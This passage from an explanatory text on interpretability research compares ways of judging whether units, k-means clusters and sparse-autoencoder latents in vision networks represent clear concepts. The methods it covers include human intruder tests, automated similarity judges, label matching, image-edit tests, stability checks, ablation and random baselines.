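How hard it is to spot the intruder depends on where it comes from. A picture of the sea is easy to spot among police vans, but a wheel from another kind of van may not be. So ACE's near-perfect score doesn't contradict its poor result in Grobrügge and colleagues' study, where all the alternatives came from the same class.

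In the prediction test, people study reference images and then choose which of two new images activates a unit more. Borowski and colleagues used this task for feature visualisation, and it works equally well for directions. Unlike the intruder test, it checks whether people can apply what they have learned to a new case.

Passing the prediction test doesn't prove that a unit represents a single concept, because a polysemantic unit can pass it and still fail the intruder test. If the reference images for GoogLeNet's unit 55 include both cats and cars, a person can correctly choose a new photograph of a car over one of a plate. But in an intruder test with four cats, a car and a plate, the car looks as much like an intruder as the plate does.

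The ideal way to find out whether discovered directions are easier to understand than units would be to give people the same test for both. Wang and colleagues made a rough comparison like this in 2015, but they judged the image patches themselves rather than asking other people. The more systematic comparisons use a computer to judge.

### Units against directions, with a computer as the judge

Tests with people are slow and expensive. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, put the cost of Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's large experiment at $12,000. They replaced the human participant with a simple rule. For a direction u, let x₁ to x₉ be the nine images that activate it most. The computer compares each of the two new images x with all nine and keeps the highest similarity:

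sim(x, u) = max sim(x, xₖ), for k = 1 to 9

It then chooses the new image with the higher value. The similarity measure is usually LPIPS, which runs both images through a trained convolutional network and compares their feature maps at several layers.

Most directions scored close to the maximum on this task, so Klindt and colleagues also defined an *interpretability index*, the average similarity between pairs of the five images that activate a direction most. This index is closer to an automated intruder test, since it measures only how alike the top images look.

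To check the rule, Klindt and colleagues compared its choices with those of the people in the 2023 experiment. They measured agreement by the area under a curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The AUC reached 0.71 in the early layers of a ResNet50 and was lower in the later ones. They call this a good first approximation, and therefore restricted most of their analysis to an early layer.

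That layer has 256 units and belongs to a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Klindt and colleagues averaged each unit's response over all positions, then searched for directions with k-means, PCA, NMF, a sparse autoencoder and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. K-means did best, with an average index of −0.0159 compared with −0.0188 for the best autoencoder, on an arbitrary scale where higher is better. The k-means directions also scored higher than the single units. Using 128, 256 or 512 clusters made little difference.

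They then split the units into a more interpretable half and a less interpretable half and ran k-means on each. In both halves, the directions scored higher than the individual units, and the two sets of directions scored about the same. Units that look meaningless individually can therefore carry as much recognisable information together as units that look clear.

The directions also outperformed single units in the automated prediction task, including harder versions with less extreme images. Their advantage was largest when the computer compared images by average colour, smaller with LPIPS, and smallest when it counted two images as similar only if they had the same class label. This suggests that the directions improve on units mainly in collecting images that look alike, and less in collecting images of the same kind of thing.

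This is reasonable evidence that units are not the best directions to inspect in this layer, but it is limited. The human data cover only single units, so nobody has checked that the automated results for k-means directions agree with people's judgements. K-means may also have a built-in advantage because it groups images whose whole activation vectors are similar, while a unit's top images need only share a high activation for that unit. In an early layer, images with similar activation vectors will tend to have similar colours and textures, which is close to what LPIPS measures.

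*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes a related measure, the *MonoSemanticity score*. It compares all pairs in a large set of images and gives more weight to pairs that activate the unit strongly. It doesn't use a fixed number of top images, because some units are much more specialised than others. The score lies between −1 and 1 and applies to both the original units and the latents of an autoencoder.

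In the toy layer, suppose two cats or two cars have a similarity of 1, a cat and a car have a similarity of 0, and P5 has a similarity of 0.5 to anything else. If each pair is weighted by the product of its two activations, channel 2 scores 0.43 and the cat direction scores 0.63. The cat direction doesn't reach 1 because P5 also shows a car, so the score depends partly on whether the concept ever appears alone in the images.

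### Matching groups to labels

Human labels offer another automated test. If a collection of photographs has labels for "dog" or "striped breast", one can look for a discovered group that is active on just those photographs. The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines *precision* (the share of the group's photographs that have the label) with *recall* (the share of labelled photographs that the group covers):

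F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Comparing each label with the discovered group that matches it best can produce a high score by chance when there are thousands of groups. Suppose that 10 of 20 photographs show a dog and that each of 4,096 latents is switched on or off at random, with equal probability, for each photograph. On average, about five of the latents will match the dog label on at least 17 of the 20 photographs. A researcher who reports only the best one would claim an accuracy of at least 85 per cent, although the same latent would be right only about half the time on new photographs.

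#### A comparison on held-out images

The standard solution is to choose the group on one set of images and score it on another. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) do this for directions from several methods. They match each label to the cluster or latent with the highest F1 score on validation images, then report its F1 score on test images. They count an image as containing the concept if any of its patches activates the direction above a threshold, also set on the validation images.

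The table gives results for the image half of CLIP. COCO's labels are mostly everyday objects, such as "bus" and "pizza", and OpenSurfaces's are mostly materials, such as "granite" and "wicker". Pascal has labels for objects and their parts. A *linear separator* is a direction fitted to the labels, much like a concept activation vector. A *cluster-based separator* is fitted in the same way, but to predict whether a patch belongs to a k-means cluster.

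| Method | Use of labels | COCO | OpenSurfaces | Pascal |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear separator | To fit a direction | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| K-means, 1,000 clusters | To choose a cluster | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Cluster-based separator | To choose a cluster | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Sparse autoencoder | To choose a latent | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| K-means, using one random patch per image | To choose a cluster | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.42 |

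K-means performed surprisingly close to directions fitted to the labels, especially for materials and parts. Fitting separators to the clusters barely improved the results. Goldberg and colleagues also tested Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a language model that can read images. On COCO, its best clusters scored 0.73, while asking the model directly whether the concept was present scored 0.69. The clusters had the advantage of a threshold tuned on labelled images, so their higher score doesn't show that the model contains information missing from its answers.

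The autoencoder's lower scores are hard to interpret because the comparison was unequal. The researchers used an existing autoencoder for a single late layer of CLIP, whereas the other methods could use the best of six layers for each concept and had been fitted to training images from the same datasets. The results don't show that k-means is better than an autoencoder trained on the same layer and data.

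Using held-out images removes the inflated scores, but the test still covers only the groups that match a label. COCO supplied 29 labels, so at least 971 of the 1,000 clusters in a layer were not counted in the result. The score would be the same whether those clusters were sensible concepts without a label or meaningless mixtures. As in Rumbelow's test on AxBench, the labels were also used to find the right cluster.

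The same study gives a reason to be careful with tests that use only the strongest examples. For linear separators in Llama, Goldberg and colleagues measured how many of the patches showing a material had a higher activation than 98 per cent of patches from images without it. Even in the best layers, the average was only about 40 per cent. Detection worked best with a threshold that only the top 5 to 10 per cent of the concept's own patches exceeded. A direction's strongest examples can thus be reliable while most of its activations are ambiguous, and a person who sees only the strongest examples will overestimate how clearly the direction represents the concept. The detection scores of the autoencoder's latents, by contrast, varied little with the threshold.

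#### Several latents for one label

Choosing one latent per label is unfair to an autoencoder that has split a concept into several. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, therefore allow a small team of latents to match a label. They treat each latent as either active or inactive on an image and proceed as follows:

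1. Choose the latent that best matches the labelled images, with more emphasis on precision than on recall.
2. Remove the images it covers from the list of labelled images.
3. Choose the latent that best matches the remaining ones, and add it to the team.
4. Stop when another latent no longer raises the team's F1 score, or when the team has three members.

A set of latents counts as active on a photograph if any latent in the set is active. Suppose that 20 of 100 photographs show cats. One latent is active on 12 of these and on nothing else, so its F1 score is 0.75. Another is active on the other 8 cats and on 2 dogs. Together they are active on all 20 cats and the 2 dogs, which raises the F1 score to 0.95.

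Removing covered images makes a large difference. Klotz and colleagues compared this procedure, allowing teams of ten latents, with taking the ten latents that matched best individually. For an autoencoder with 2,048 latents, the procedure scored 0.40 on COCO after subtracting a baseline, compared with 0.16 for the ten best individual latents. Those ten apparently cover many of the same images, so combining them adds mistakes without finding many new examples.

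The baseline is meant to correct for inflated scores. It is the score from repeating the whole matching procedure with an autoencoder whose weights are still random, and it is subtracted from the trained autoencoder's score. As expected, this random score rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, so subtracting it makes dictionaries of different sizes easier to compare. But the matching score is computed on the same images used to choose the latents, so it doesn't directly estimate how a team would do on new images.

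Klotz and colleagues trained four types of autoencoder on vectors from CLIP and DINOv2, one per image. Besides COCO, they used CUB, a set of bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes, such as bill shape or the colour of the upper parts. For every type of autoencoder, small teams of latents matched the labels better than single latents did. With CLIP, even the teams matched the labels much less well than classifiers trained on them, so the vectors contain information about these attributes that no latent or small team isolates.

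Some of the failures reflect gaps in the labels more than faults in the latents. One team of latents that matched "orange upper parts" responded to orange birds in general, including birds with orange only on their undersides. The latent closest to "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes, whether or not a ball was visible. People would probably recognise "orange bird" and "tennis" straight away, and both could pass an intruder test. They fail here because the list of labels didn't include them. In other cases, a latent matches a label for the wrong reason.

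### Changing one thing in the image

If most photographs of sports balls show tennis, a tennis latent can match the "sports ball" label quite well without detecting balls. To expose such cases, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in one respect. They used an image generator to change a single attribute of a bird, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one, or to remove one kind of object from a COCO scene. In total, 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes passed checks by a classifier and by the researchers.

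The score, called TAPAScore, is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem,

where Δ_add is the average change in the team for the added attribute, and Δ_rem is the average change in the team for the removed one. Suppose there are 100 pairs. The "spotted" team switches on in 60 and off in 5, so Δ_add is 0.55. The "plain" team switches off in 50 and on in 10, so Δ_rem is −0.40. The score is 0.95 out of a possible 2. For COCO, where the edits only remove objects, the maximum is 1.

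This test often gave different results from the matching score. For TopK autoencoders trained on CLIP's vectors for birds, matching improved up to 2,048 latents, but TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Several types of autoencoder showed a milder form of this pattern on COCO. Across all the configurations tested on COCO, the correlation between the two scores was close to zero for teams and negative for single latents. On birds it was positive. The decline was smaller with DINOv2, so dictionary size alone doesn't explain it.

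Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, which is sensible for data like theirs. Their bird collection is small and specialised, and larger dictionaries sometimes reconstructed new bird images worse than smaller ones did, a sign of overfitting. However, the best size for a network's responses to millions of varied images could be much larger.

The edits aren't perfect. In a blind check, Klotz and colleagues rejected about 11 per cent of the bird pairs that the classifier had passed. They also measured how often teams for *other* attributes changed when they should have stayed the same, which averaged 0.12 for COCO scenes and 0.21 for birds. They consider these rates low, but a change in about a fifth of cases for birds is not negligible. The changes could come from unselective latents or from edits that altered more than intended.

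### Whether a second run finds the same groups

Stability tests repeat the discovery method with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the data, and compare the two resulting dictionaries. One can report the share of entries whose match in the other dictionary is closer than some threshold. This avoids the ambiguity of reporting the average similarity between matched entries, as Fel and colleagues did for TopK autoencoders on DINOv2.

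The similarity of 0.54 between the two runs is well above chance. In a space of 768 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.04, and the best of 2,000 random candidates would reach only about 0.12. The runs clearly have something in common, but not enough to treat an individual latent as an established finding. The relaxed archetypal version was much more stable.

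A dictionary's entries can differ between training runs and still describe something real. Suppose a layer represents the orientation of curves as a circle, and an autoencoder covers it with four entries at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. A second run might place its four entries at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. Each entry's closest match in the other run then has a cosine similarity of only 0.71, although both runs found the same circle. Comparing the planes spanned by the two sets of entries would show perfect agreement. For continuous concepts, whether the result looks stable can therefore depend on what is compared.

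Groups should also remain stable under reasonable changes of settings. In Klotz and colleagues' examples, the four strongest images for "giraffe" were all correct with 256 latents and with 2,048, and with either matching rule. For "horse", the strongest images from the larger dictionary included a dog and a bench. With the smaller dictionary, the images for the best single latent also included a dog, while those for the team of latents all showed horses. Four images per concept are weak evidence, but they suggest that some concepts are much less sensitive to the settings than others, a difference that an average over the whole dictionary would hide.

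High stability does not guarantee meaning, as SVD's "cat plus car" shows. Mahner and colleagues' results suggest the same for real networks, since repeated runs agreed closely but people could not interpret most of the least universal dimensions.

### Removing or replacing a concept

Neither recognisability nor stability shows that the network uses a group. For this, one has to intervene inside the network. *Ablation* removes a concept's contribution from the activation vector a and runs the remaining layers on the result:

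a′ = a − zᵢDᵢ

Here Dᵢ is the concept's direction and zᵢ its strength. *Substitution* puts another concept in its place at the same strength:

a″ = a − zᵢDᵢ + zᵢDⱼ

In the toy layer, removing the cat from P5 changes (2, 4, 2) to (0, 2, 2), and the cat score falls from 1 to −1. Replacing the cat in P1 with a car changes (2, 2, 0) to (0, 2, 2), and the score falls from 2 to −1. Setting channel 2 to zero doesn't change the score, although the channel responds to every cat. Substitution is the more specific test, because we can predict which output should replace the original. If a network labels a photograph "cat", and swapping the direction changes the label to "car", the direction evidently encodes the difference between the two.

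Both interventions can give misleading results. The altered vector may be unlike any that the network normally produces, and the output might change for that reason alone. A fair control changes the vector by the same amount in a random direction. A lack of effect is also ambiguous, because removing one latent may change very little if another carries the same information and the later layers can use either.

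Goldberg and colleagues used a random control in a related experiment on attention heads. For each concept, they identified heads that appeared to strengthen its direction, removed them one after another, and compared the effect with 64 random orders of removal. In 80 of 83 cases, the selected heads did more than random ones to keep the concept's strongest activations apart from its typical ones. This is good evidence about what produces the concept's activations, but it doesn't show that the model's answers depend on them, because the experiment didn't measure the output.

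The edited bird images have the same limit. They show that changing a bird's breast changes a latent, but a latent can track an attribute perfectly without affecting anything later in the network. Klotz and colleagues suggest changing the latents directly as a next step. Bau and colleagues tested this kind of influence in their ski-resort experiment by switching off units and measuring the effect on classification, but only for single units.

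### What random baselines can refute

A measure is useful only if it gives meaningless input a low score. Klotz and colleagues therefore tested several published measures on an untrained autoencoder and on purely random activations. Their matching score dropped markedly in both cases, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero, but the average MonoSemanticity score changed little. Another measure, which checks whether images that are neighbours in the original activation space remain neighbours in the autoencoder's code, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

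The MonoSemanticity score was designed to rate individual latents, as Klotz and colleagues acknowledge, so it may still help find the clearest ones in a dictionary. But a high average evidently doesn't show that an autoencoder has learned anything. The neighbour measure failed because it is based on how well the original space is preserved. Random weights can preserve it quite well, and doing so has little to do with dividing the space into concepts.

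A stricter baseline applies the full discovery method to a network that has never been trained. Klindt and colleagues take up this question from Bricken and colleagues, who asked whether the interpretability of directions comes from the model or from the data. These controls are easy to confuse:

| Baseline | What is random | What a clearly better real score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random activations | The activations being tested | The score depends on the images |
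| Untrained autoencoder | The dictionary and its encoder | Fitting the dictionary helped |
| Untrained network | The weights of the network under study | Training the network helped |

An untrained network can produce recognisable groups. A lawn and a road have different colours and textures, so even random filters respond to them differently, and k-means can separate them. People would easily name the clusters "grass" and "road", although the network has learned neither concept. This is a particular concern for early layers and for measures based on colour, where Klindt and colleagues found the largest advantage of directions over units.

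If an untrained network scores as well as a trained one, people's recognition of the groups doesn't show that the network learned those concepts. The trained network's activations still separate grass from road, and its later layers may use that difference, though only an intervention could establish whether they do. Equal scores may also mean that the test is too easy to detect what training added. Dravid and colleagues' comparison between networks was more demanding, since untrained networks had very few matching units.
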